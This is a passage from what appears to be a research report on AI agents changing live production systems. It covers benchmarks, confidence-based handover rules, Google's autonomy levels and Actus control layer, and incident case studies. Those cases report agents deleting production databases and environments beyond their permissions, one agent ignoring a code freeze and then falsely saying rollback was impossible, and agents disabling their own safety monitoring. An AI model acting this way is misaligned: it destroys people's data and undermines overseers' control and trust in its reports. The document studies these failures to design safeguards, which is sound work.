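The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones. They overstepped most often in the jobs closest to running a live service, taking actions that were too broad in 59.8% of deployment and traffic jobs and 77.2% of infrastructure and monitoring jobs, compared with at most 37.6% in any other group. A change to a shared routing rule can affect every service that uses the rule, even if the request mentions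 only one.

How often an agent asked for clarification depended on both the model and the program that ran it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. It had the most safe successes (36.8% of all runs), so it would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only successes, but it also had the most violations (46.3%). Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program, Codex, but in 10.5% in the open-source program OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user questions.

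These rates probably overstate what would happen at a bank. Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmations that agents normally request before risky commands. They also simulated tools too large to run in the test, including the one that controls Kubernetes. Each job has a single approved action, so some defensible alternatives may count as violations. Two of the three models are small ones from 2025, and stronger models may ask more often. But an agent left to act alone at night would also work without confirmations, and on-call engineers often write short, vague messages.

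The easiest remedy is for engineers to name the exact resource in every request. A deterministic check could also block any deletion whose target does not appear word for word in the engineer's instruction. It would have to compare the target with the original instruction rather than the agent's plan, because an agent that has guessed `tmp/refund-fix` will use that exact name in its own command.

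### Confidence as a trigger for handing over

If agents could accurately estimate their chance of failing, a company could let them handle the safe cases and send the rest to an engineer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, calculate when an agent should act and when it should ask a person. If the agent acts, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong times the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is the person's time. The agent should act only when its chance of being wrong is less than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error.

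If an engineer's review costs $20 and a bad change costs $2,000, an agent should act without review only when its confidence is at least 99%. If the mistake could delete a database and cost $2 million, the threshold rises to 99.999%. By the rule of three, confirming that the agent is right that often when it reports such confidence would take 300,000 of those cases without an error. For irreversible actions, a company would do better to require approval regardless of the confidence the agent reports.

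The rule also assumes that the agent correctly estimates its own chances. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on simple predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how much risk they took, even within the same family. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended to ask for help until its accuracy reached 91%. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change how often its agent asks for help without changing its instructions.

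None of the eight is among today's strongest models. One model improved a great deal when the researchers trained it to calculate the expected costs, making almost every decision correctly, even on a kind of prediction it had not trained on. But each question included a figure for how accurate the prediction was likely to be, which an agent repairing a payment service does not have. Without that figure, the model invented one, and its decisions were right only about 84% of the time.

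A handover rule needs an agent to be less confident when it is about to fail, not just right about its average success rate. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its reports to pick out the failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability as the probability that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers improved most models' accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

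Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished and had seen every error message. A company that wants to prevent a bad change has to ask before the agent acts, when the agent has less information.

Even with a much better confidence signal, the company would still need its other safeguards. Suppose the payment company's agent gets 1% of its 1,500 monthly rollouts wrong, or 15, and hands the 150 it is least confident about to engineers, who correct any mistakes they find. If its confidence carries no information, the engineers will catch one or two of the 15. If the signal is good enough for them to catch 12, three bad rollouts remain among the other 1,350, or 0.22%. That is just within the 0.26% the company could tolerate with a canary that misses one bad rollout in ten, but about seven times the 0.03% it could tolerate without a canary. The canary may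 also find these three harder to catch, because the agent reported higher confidence in them.

An agent's low stated confidence can reasonably trigger extra handovers to an engineer, but high confidence should not cancel a handover that a fixed rule requires. The rules could require a handover for any change that deletes data, affects a shared system or has more than one possible target. The company could also have the agent plan each change five times without carrying it out, and bring in an engineer if the plans differ in substance. This would expose many of an erratic agent's mistakes, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

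## Records from production: human-run changes and deployed agents

Production records also show how often changes made by people fail, which a company has to know before it can hold an agent to the same standard. The best-known public figures come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that began surveying software teams in 2014 and became part of Google in 2018.

### How often people's changes fail

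DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the latest DORA report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. Only 8.5% of teams had a change failure rate of 2% or less, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* The rate was above 16% for 39.5% of teams and between 8% and 16% for 26%, a range that includes the median team. After a failed deployment, 21.3% of teams restored service within an hour, while 15.3% needed more than a week.

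These are the respondents' own estimates, not counts from release logs, and they are more than a year old. DORA decided not to run a survey in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). The figures therefore mostly describe work before agents became common. The journalist Jennifer Riggins notes in an interview that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an AI agent (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*).

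The *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* from DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, uses a much lower industry benchmark of 4%. Part of the gap may come from how each source averages. Suppose nine teams each make ten changes a month and 15% of those changes fail, while a tenth team makes 1,000 changes and 2% fail. The typical team has a failure rate of 15%, but only about 3% of all changes fail. In practice, teams that deploy more often tend to have lower failure rates, so a survey that counts each team once will give a higher figure than a count of changes.

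Matching the middle team in the survey would be a low standard for an agent. The payment company makes 1,500 rollouts a month, so even an 8% failure rate would mean 120 failures a month. It can tolerate a rate of about 3% if its canary catches every bad rollout, and far less if the canary misses some. The comparison is rough because teams in the survey count small failures as well as full outages. A company that wants to use human parity as its standard should measure its own engineers on the same kinds of change it plans to give the agent.

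Better changes would also prevent only some outages. In *How to fight production incidents?* (2022), Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues traced 39.5% of severe incidents in one large cloud service to bugs in code or configuration. Even with an agent that never wrote a faulty line, that service would still have had about 60% of its severe incidents. Google's estimate that changes cause roughly 70% of outages does not necessarily conflict with this, because a change can trigger an outage without containing a bug. For example, a correct release may restart every server at once and overload a database. A bug can also stay in the code for months and cause an outage only when traffic rises.

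### AI use and failed changes

Based on its 2025 survey, DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report being more effective but also having less stable software delivery (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). AI use was associated with lower throughput a year earlier and higher throughput in 2025, but with more instability in both years.

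The survey does not show how many more changes fail. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the effects are relative because they are expressed in standard deviations. The survey also does not show that AI caused the instability. Google Cloud plausibly argues that AI produces more changes than weak tests and slow feedback can handle, but teams that were already releasing quickly and causing failures may also have adopted AI first. In addition, each respondent reported both their own AI use and their own failures.

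A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes is also growing. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's report on the financial return from AI, describes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If such a company also went from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, its failed changes would increase from 50 to 120 a month. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled and that the company reviewed its testing and its rollback capacity. Anthropic's merged changes grew much faster, from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September, according to figures that Riggins quotes to Coelho.

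A single company would struggle to notice a rise of one percentage point. The payment company would need about 8,000 changes made with AI and 8,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,500 rollouts a month, that would take almost 11 months, and the AI models would probably change in that time.

Vendors report larger effects. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* draws on records from 22,000 developers and finds that incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose by 242.7%, while pull requests merged without review rose by 31%. Faros sells tools for measuring this kind of problem, and the page does not give the number of incidents before the rise. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* gives the same 242.7% increase, probably from the same data, but also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. These two increases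 are hard to reconcile, because Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, which would mean that incidents per developer almost quadrupled. Faros may have averaged each figure over a different group of companies, but 242.7% is too uncertain for a company to use in planning.

Faros and Google Cloud's DORA program also disagree about who is at risk. DORA says that strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback protect a team. Faros found no evidence that companies with strong engineering before AI were better protected. DX's data suggest that the results differ by company, since many now have change failure rates of 1% or 7%, three percentage points from the 4% benchmark. The industry average therefore would not help a company predict whether its own rate will rise or fall.

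All these figures concern code that people write with AI's help and then release through their usual process, so they include little about agents that act on live systems themselves. Google has published the fullest account of such agents.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide operations work into steps and define five levels of autonomy based on which steps software takes over. Software monitors for problems at every level.

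| Level | Who investigates | Who approves a repair | Who carries it out | Who plans a series of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

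L3 covers only specific, well-defined situations, such as a known fault with a known repair. An L4 agent would handle unfamiliar incidents from start to finish, try another repair if the first failed, and reverse any action that made things worse.

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for safety because, from L3 on, nobody reviews a repair before it happens. Google requires an agent to show "statistically significant success rates" before it takes this step, but does not publish the required rate or the number of incidents in the test.

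To measure success, Google needs to know the right repair for each past incident. Its engineers had rarely recorded this in a usable form, as Haria's remark about 99% of incidents suggests. A program now reconstructs what they did from chat messages, notes and commands. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the program proposes which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the proposal. Google calls expert-verified answers "gold data" and uses them to estimate how far it can trust software-labelled answers.

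Google tests its agents on recent incidents every night. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, and ordinary software checks that the final repair exactly matches the gold answer, which is the repair the engineer made. An agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the right program and version. This is stricter than many published benchmarks, and it would catch the agents in earlier experiments that found the faulty service but chose the wrong action. However, the test gives no credit for a repair better than the engineer's, and it rewards agents for copying an engineer's mistakes. Those mistakes might include wrong suggestions that a tired engineer accepted just to close the incident.

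### How AI Operator handles an alert

AI Operator is meant to respond to alerts before a person does. When an alert arrives, it runs several investigations in parallel, using logs, the state of the live system and examples of how experts handled similar incidents. It can start more agents to examine a difficult part. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it pages an engineer and passes on its notes. Otherwise it chooses a repair. It works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

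AI Operator can carry out the repair only through Actus, a separate control layer that controls which actions are allowed on the live system. Suppose the payment company used the same design and ran its service at four sites, each able to handle 400 requests a second. At 3 a.m., with total traffic at 600 requests a second, one site starts to fail.

1. Actus keeps a registry of approved tools and shows the agent those it may use. One of them drains a site, which means sending its traffic elsewhere. The agent cannot run a script of its own.
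2. The agent asks to drain the failing site. Actus adds any missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effect without changing anything. It also confirms that the request belongs to an open incident, looks for other actions under way at the same time and checks for spare capacity. The three remaining sites can handle 1,200 requests a second, twice the current traffic.
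4. Actus decides whether the agent may proceed alone. If the risk is high or the live system is behaving strangely, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. At an evening peak of 1,400 requests a second, the drain would overload the other sites, so it should not go ahead automatically.
5. Actus starts the drain and keeps checking whether it has succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and proposes another repair.
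6. Engineers can press what Google calls a red button at any time. It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once.

Google adds limits outside Actus. Each agent has its own identity and gets access only when needed, so it never uses an engineer's login. Rate limits stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop. Google also wants its underlying tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whether an agent or a person uses them. This last rule is probably the most useful for other companies to copy, because it would also have prevented some human mistakes.

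The design follows the earlier argument for putting a simple check in front of an untrusted agent, but it is unclear how closely. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the safety limits as deterministic, but they also call the control layer an agent and do not explain how it calculates risk. If a language model contributes to the risk score, a company copying the design could not test the decision to allow L3 as thoroughly as it could test a capacity limit.

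Actus can also approve a repair that is safe but useless. If the failing site's real problem is a database that all four sites share, draining the site passes every check but leaves customers waiting while the agent tries something else. A cleared alert is weak evidence of a repair, since draining a site can silence its alert while the fault remains. Leaving the fault in place is often acceptable during an incident, because engineers usually restore service first and look for the permanent fix later, but somebody has to make sure that the later work happens.

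### What Google has measured

Google's strongest result comes from an A/B test that compared incidents with and without a new AI tool. The tool gave the engineer on call one likely cause and some steps for checking it. The average time to mitigate, meaning the time until the harm to users stops, fell by 10%. The same improvement would reduce the payment company's average from 30 minutes to 27, which would make little difference to a service allowed only 4.32 minutes of downtime a month.

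Google also reports that incidents took roughly 44% less time to mitigate with its investigation dashboards. The dashboards use AI to select graphs, recent changes and similar past incidents for the engineer, and they run more than a hundred checks that product teams wrote for their own services. The 44% figure is harder to interpret, because it covers only "supported incidents" and Google doesn't explain what it compared them with. Product teams are more likely to have written checks for familiar faults, which people can fix quickly anyway.

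Both figures measure tools that help a person, so they don't show how well AI Operator does when it acts alone. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and describes one in which it got the cause wrong and failed to fix the problem. Google does not publish how often such failures happen, or how often an autonomous action was wrong or did harm.

Without that rate, the number of incidents is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose AI Operator had run on 5,000 incidents, passed 1,000 to engineers, proposed repairs for approval in 3,700 and acted alone in 300. If all 300 actions had gone well, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. If it had acted alone in 3,000 and all had gone well, the limit would be 0.1%. Google's account is consistent with both cases, and with one in which dozens of autonomous actions went wrong.

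It is therefore impossible to say whether AI Operator handles minor incidents better or worse than Google's engineers. People outside Google also cannot tell how much of its safety comes from the agent itself and how much from Actus. If Actus blocks one request in 1,000, the agent seldom proposes anything that breaks the rules. If it blocks one in five, another company would take a serious risk by using a similar agent without an equally good control layer.

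Google could answer much of this without revealing anything about its systems. It stores a record of every run, so it should know how many L3 actions Actus took, how many made matters worse and how many requests Actus refused. The share of L2 proposals that engineers rejected would be almost as useful. Companies rarely publish failure rates for their human operators either, so the omission is not evidence that the results are bad.

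### Amazon's figures

Amazon sells a similar product, AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates alerts and proposes repairs. AWS says early customers and partners reported "up to 75%" lower average repair times, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. It does not say how many incidents or customers these figures cover. The 75% is the best result reported, so a typical customer may have gained much less.

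The 94% accuracy figure would be more informative if the number of incidents were known. If the agent was right in 47 of 50 incidents, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 99%, but if it was right in 4,700 of 5,000, the range would be only about 93% to 95%. The figure is twice the 47% that the best model scored in Artificial Analysis's diagnosis test in May 2026. The customers' incidents may have been easier, or the customers may have judged the answers less strictly.

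AWS also published a sample design in which a second agent turns the diagnosis into a repair. The agent, Kiro CLI, edits configuration files in a code repository and never touches the live system. It is instructed to change at most three files, delete nothing and make no change if it is unsure. Ordinary software then checks how many files changed, whether any of them are protected and whether they are valid. A developer reviews the result, and the normal release process deploys it.

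This corresponds roughly to L2, since a person approves every repair. Making the repair through the repository, rather than directly, means that it will survive the next restart and somebody can trace it afterwards. But it is slower, and the automatic checks would miss many of the errors that appeared in experiments. For example, they would accept a file that keeps backups for seven days instead of 30, because the file is valid. The developer would have to notice the mistake, possibly at 2 a.m. during an outage and with a convincing explanation from the agent attached.

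### Who decides whether a rollout continues

Software has been making rollout decisions for years, mostly without language models. In automated canary analysis, a program uses a statistical test to compare the canary with the control on each measurement, then combines the results into a score. A high score lets the rollout continue, a low score triggers a rollback, and a score in between usually goes to an engineer. Netflix and Google released one such program, Kayenta, in 2018.

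The program combines the measurements because separate tests would stop too many good releases. If it compares 30 measurements and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of healthy releases will set off at least one, assuming the measurements are independent. At 50 rollouts a day, that would be about 13 unnecessary stops. A combined score avoids most of these, but it can also hide a serious problem. A release that doubles the number of failed payments and leaves the other 29 measurements unchanged would still pass 97% of the comparisons. Engineers therefore mark some measurements as critical, and a bad result on any one of these stops the rollout.

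An AI model could help choose the measurements, or investigate an uncertain score before an engineer looks at it. Malesevic and Heiser describe a related use of AI at Google, where agents collect signals from a service and feed them to a forecasting model, which raises an alert when the service departs from its usual behaviour. This helps with cloud products whose customers use them so differently that no fixed threshold suits everyone. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that the launch of a new feature can look like a failure, and canaries run during launches.

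Google expects fixed waits at each rollout stage to become a bottleneck as the number of changes grows in the AI era. Its paper recommends "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts" as future work. These would judge a release's health continuously and at machine speed, but the paper gives no results from such a system. Faster decisions would be safer only if the system still gathered enough evidence in the shorter time. Shorter waits would make slow faults harder to catch, such as a memory leak or a connection limit that matters only at full rollout.

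The paper also recommends fixing forward, in which an AI writes and deploys a small patch instead of rolling back. This would keep the security fixes that a rollback might remove. But the patch is a new change written in a hurry, and it may also fail. If 5% of patches and 1% of rollbacks make the outage worse, a company should fix forward only when a rollback would lose something important. Switching off the faulty part with a feature flag, which Google also recommends, is often safer than either.

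### Applying these records to a bank or a hospital supplier

Google and AWS are cloud providers, and their results may not carry over to regulated companies. To copy Actus, a bank would need tools that support a dry run, current data on spare capacity and a reliable map of which systems depend on which. Google built these for itself over many years. A bank often runs software from suppliers, and some of that software may offer no way to predict the effect of a change without making the change. The bank could still let an agent investigate such a system, but would have little basis for letting the agent repair the system alone.

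Financial companies may also have less to gain from speed. In DX's data, financial services and traditional industries deliver software most slowly but report the highest software quality. Although the quality ratings are employees' opinions rather than counts of failures, they suggest that many employees would see a faster but less stable process as a step backwards.

Most companies also have too few incidents to repeat Google's measurements. Repair times vary greatly, and a few long outages can dominate the average. If the standard deviation of repair times equals their average, a company needs about 3,000 incidents to have a good chance of detecting a 10% improvement in an A/B test. The payment company, with 50 real incidents a month, would need five years to collect that many. It could detect a 44% improvement with about 160 incidents, which would take a little over three months. A smaller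 company would probably never be able to tell whether an agent had improved its repair times by 10%.

A bank can still collect the figures Google leaves out. It could run the agent at L2 and record, for each kind of repair, whether the engineer accepted the proposal unchanged and whether the repair worked. After 300 successes in a row, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1%. A bank with 50 incidents a month would need six months to reach 300 if every incident called for the same kind of repair, but two and a half years if only ten a month did. If the engineers approve proposals out of habit, the bank will record their agreement as the agent's success, so it should occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be wrong and count how many of these the engineers approve.

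## Incidents in which a change took down a live system

Google and AWS publish little about their agents' failures. Reports of individual outages give more detail, often including what access the agent or engineer had and why nothing stopped the change. Outages caused by people and ordinary automation offer a comparison.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage came after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The reports do not say what the engineers had asked it to change.

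Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, so outsiders can't tell why recovery took so long. For a service with a 99.9% availability target, 13 hours of full outage would use up 18 months of error budget.

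Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon's chatbot Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Verge quotes Amazon as saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that there was a second incident. Both statements could be true if the problem affected only an internal system.

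Amazon's explanation covers why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test systems, and a person with the same permissions could have deleted the live one by mistake. An engineer who knew customers were using the environment would probably have looked for a smaller change or built the replacement first.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but how often it happens also matters. Suppose engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete something once in 20,000 changes, and an agent does so once in 1,000. The same misconfigured role then leads to 20 times as many wrongful deletions per change when an agent uses it.

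The choice of label also affects failure counts. Somebody could nearly always have given the agent narrower permissions, so a company that calls every such case user error will record almost no agent errors. A company that blames the agent whenever one was involved will make agents look worse than people whose mistakes had the same cause. The change failure rate avoids this problem because it counts failed changes regardless of fault. A company could calculate it separately for changes made by agents and by people with similar permissions.

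The same dispute arose in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that none involved code written by AI and only one involved AI at all. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The case also shows that an agent without write access can contribute to an outage.

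### Replit and the ignored code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

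The agent could do this because development and production shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin repeated it many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

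When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A language model can give a plausible but incorrect explanation of its actions, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. An investigator should rely on the command log instead.

A developer who believed that the database held only test data might well have wiped it, but after eleven warnings not to change anything, they would probably have asked first. Replit responded by separating development from production databases and promising a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the stronger fix because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Replit now gives published applications their own production database.

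### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.

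The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete production data. Railway's programming interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

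According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. Ji and colleagues attribute the incident partly to an instruction that did not enforce the staging-only limit. A clearer instruction might have helped, but the agent had already disregarded a more general one.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

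Crane wrote his account just over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of the customer's data, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable, but Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters.

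The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited to one environment. Crane says they could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have let the agent finish its task without giving it access to the production database.

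To guard against accidental deletion, Railway already kept a volume's data for 48 hours after someone deleted it through the website, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Agents mostly use the programming interface, so a company should check that protections designed for people also apply there. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

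A person had apparently made much the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported that, while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, they had deleted the one with the production data, using the same command. A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. It is unclear from the post whether an AI tool was involved.

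The customer had intended to delete a production volume but chose the wrong one. PocketOS's agent had no reason to delete anything, and it used a credential meant for other work. An engineer in a hurry might also have used that credential, but would probably have realised that the deletion went far beyond the task.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

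### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after an error that ordinary release software could have prevented. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. Knight had written the code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. Nobody reviewed the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

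The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted filled shares and did not retest the old code. The new code reused the setting that had switched on the old code, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling without a limit. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of about 19,000 per order.

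Knight had installed the code in stages over several days. The staged installation probably revealed nothing because the programme had not started, so no customer's order used the new setting. A canary release is useful only if the servers that receive the change first also handle the work it affects.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to repair the system while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses.

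Abdelwahab writes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. Knight's engineers also kept going, under pressure and with a wrong diagnosis. They would have done better to disconnect the system from the market, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

Knight did not need an agent to copy the code to all eight servers, though one following a checklist might have done so. A short script could have compared the versions on the servers, and a deterministic check could have stopped the system when it sent orders for more shares than customers had requested. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the system after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

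### CrowdStrike's update and AWS's address records

CrowdStrike's security software for Windows regularly receives files containing new rules for detecting attacks. On 19 July 2024, one such file crashed millions of computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that checked the rules was built for 21 input values, but the program that applied them on customers' computers received only 20. When a rule called for the 21st, the software read past the end of the list of inputs and Windows crashed.

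CrowdStrike had a deterministic check, but a bug in it let the faulty file through. The company also trusted the check because, by its own count, it had released four sets of rules of this type in March and April without trouble. Even if those releases were comparable to the faulty one, four successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 53%. They probably were not comparable, because CrowdStrike had no test for a rule that looked for a specific value in the 21st field.

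CrowdStrike released new versions of its software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it did not do this with rule files, according to The Stack. Sending the file to 1% of computers first would probably have revealed the fault before it reached the other 99%. Getting about 99% of the affected software back online took ten days. CrowdStrike has since added more stages and checks to the release of these files, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

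Companies sometimes treat configuration as less risky than code and release it with fewer precautions. If an agent edits mostly configuration, its changes could bypass the release stages that would catch its errors.

The AWS outage of October 2025 started in automated software, without anyone making a change that night. The software keeps network addresses up to date for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans that list the addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. Two of those copies interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

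The first copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then took unusually long to apply it. Meanwhile, the second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first copy then applied its plan, overwriting the newer one, and the second copy deleted the first copy's plan because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region pointing to no servers, and the software could not repair the record.

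Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses an hour and 45 minutes later. But the wider disruption continued for nearly 12 hours because other systems had fallen behind and could not catch up. The system that manages AWS's servers became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all, and engineers had no established procedure for this. AWS switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix the fault.

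The first copy's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the copy acted, and an agent's check can fail in the same way. Suppose the payment company's check approves a connection limit for 20 copies of the service, and the company adds five more copies while the agent waits for an engineer's approval. The total number of connections could then exceed what the database accepts, so the release system should repeat the check immediately before it applies the change.

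### What would have contained the damage

The table gives a judgement on each case. Several are uncertain because the companies did not publish enough detail.

| Case | A person with the same access would probably have done the same | Staged rollout | Narrower permissions | Tested backup or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Possibly; the original task is not public | Yes, if Kiro had built the replacement first | Yes | Might have shortened the outage |
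| Replit | Unlikely after eleven warnings | No | Yes | Rollback worked once Lemkin tried it |
| PocketOS | Unlikely, though a customer made a similar mistake | No | Yes | Yes, if stored separately |
| Knight Capital | Yes, a person did | Only if it had used the new kind of order | A limit on outgoing orders would have helped | A test would have shown that rollback was unsafe |
| CrowdStrike | Yes, people released the file | Yes | No | Not enough once computers had crashed |
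| DynamoDB | Not comparable; software acted alone | No, the fault was already in place | A ban on deleting a plan in use would have helped | Would have shortened only the first part |

Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage in all three agent cases, partly because the agents deleted things and a deletion takes effect everywhere at once. Three cases are too few to show that permissions matter more than staged rollouts for agents in general.

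Companies give engineers broad access partly because they expect them not to use most of it. An engineer's token may be able to delete every database, but the company trusts the engineer not to do that. An agent using the same token has the same access but not the same understanding of what that access is for. It should therefore have narrower permissions than the person it works for, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

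This is easy when the agent doesn't need access to production, as at PocketOS, and harder when its job is to repair production. A company can still block certain actions, such as deleting a database, or make them reversible. AWS is adding another kind of limit after the DynamoDB outage, a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when automated health checks fail. A similar cap would let an agent restart two of the payment service's 20 copies, but not all 20 at once.

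Software restrictions can also fail. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to stop an agent from acting before a person approved its plan. A company should test such restrictions by trying to break them, rather than rely on the vendor's description.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The three agent incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many times agents have changed live systems without causing harm. If those incidents were the only failures, the rate would be one in 10,000 over 30,000 changes, or one in 100 million over 300 million changes.

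The number of failures is also uncertain. AWS promises a public report only when an incident broadly and significantly affects customers. By Amazon's description, the Kiro outage did not meet that threshold, and it became widely known only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon says it reviews incidents internally regardless of their effect on customers, so it may have the records to calculate a failure rate itself.

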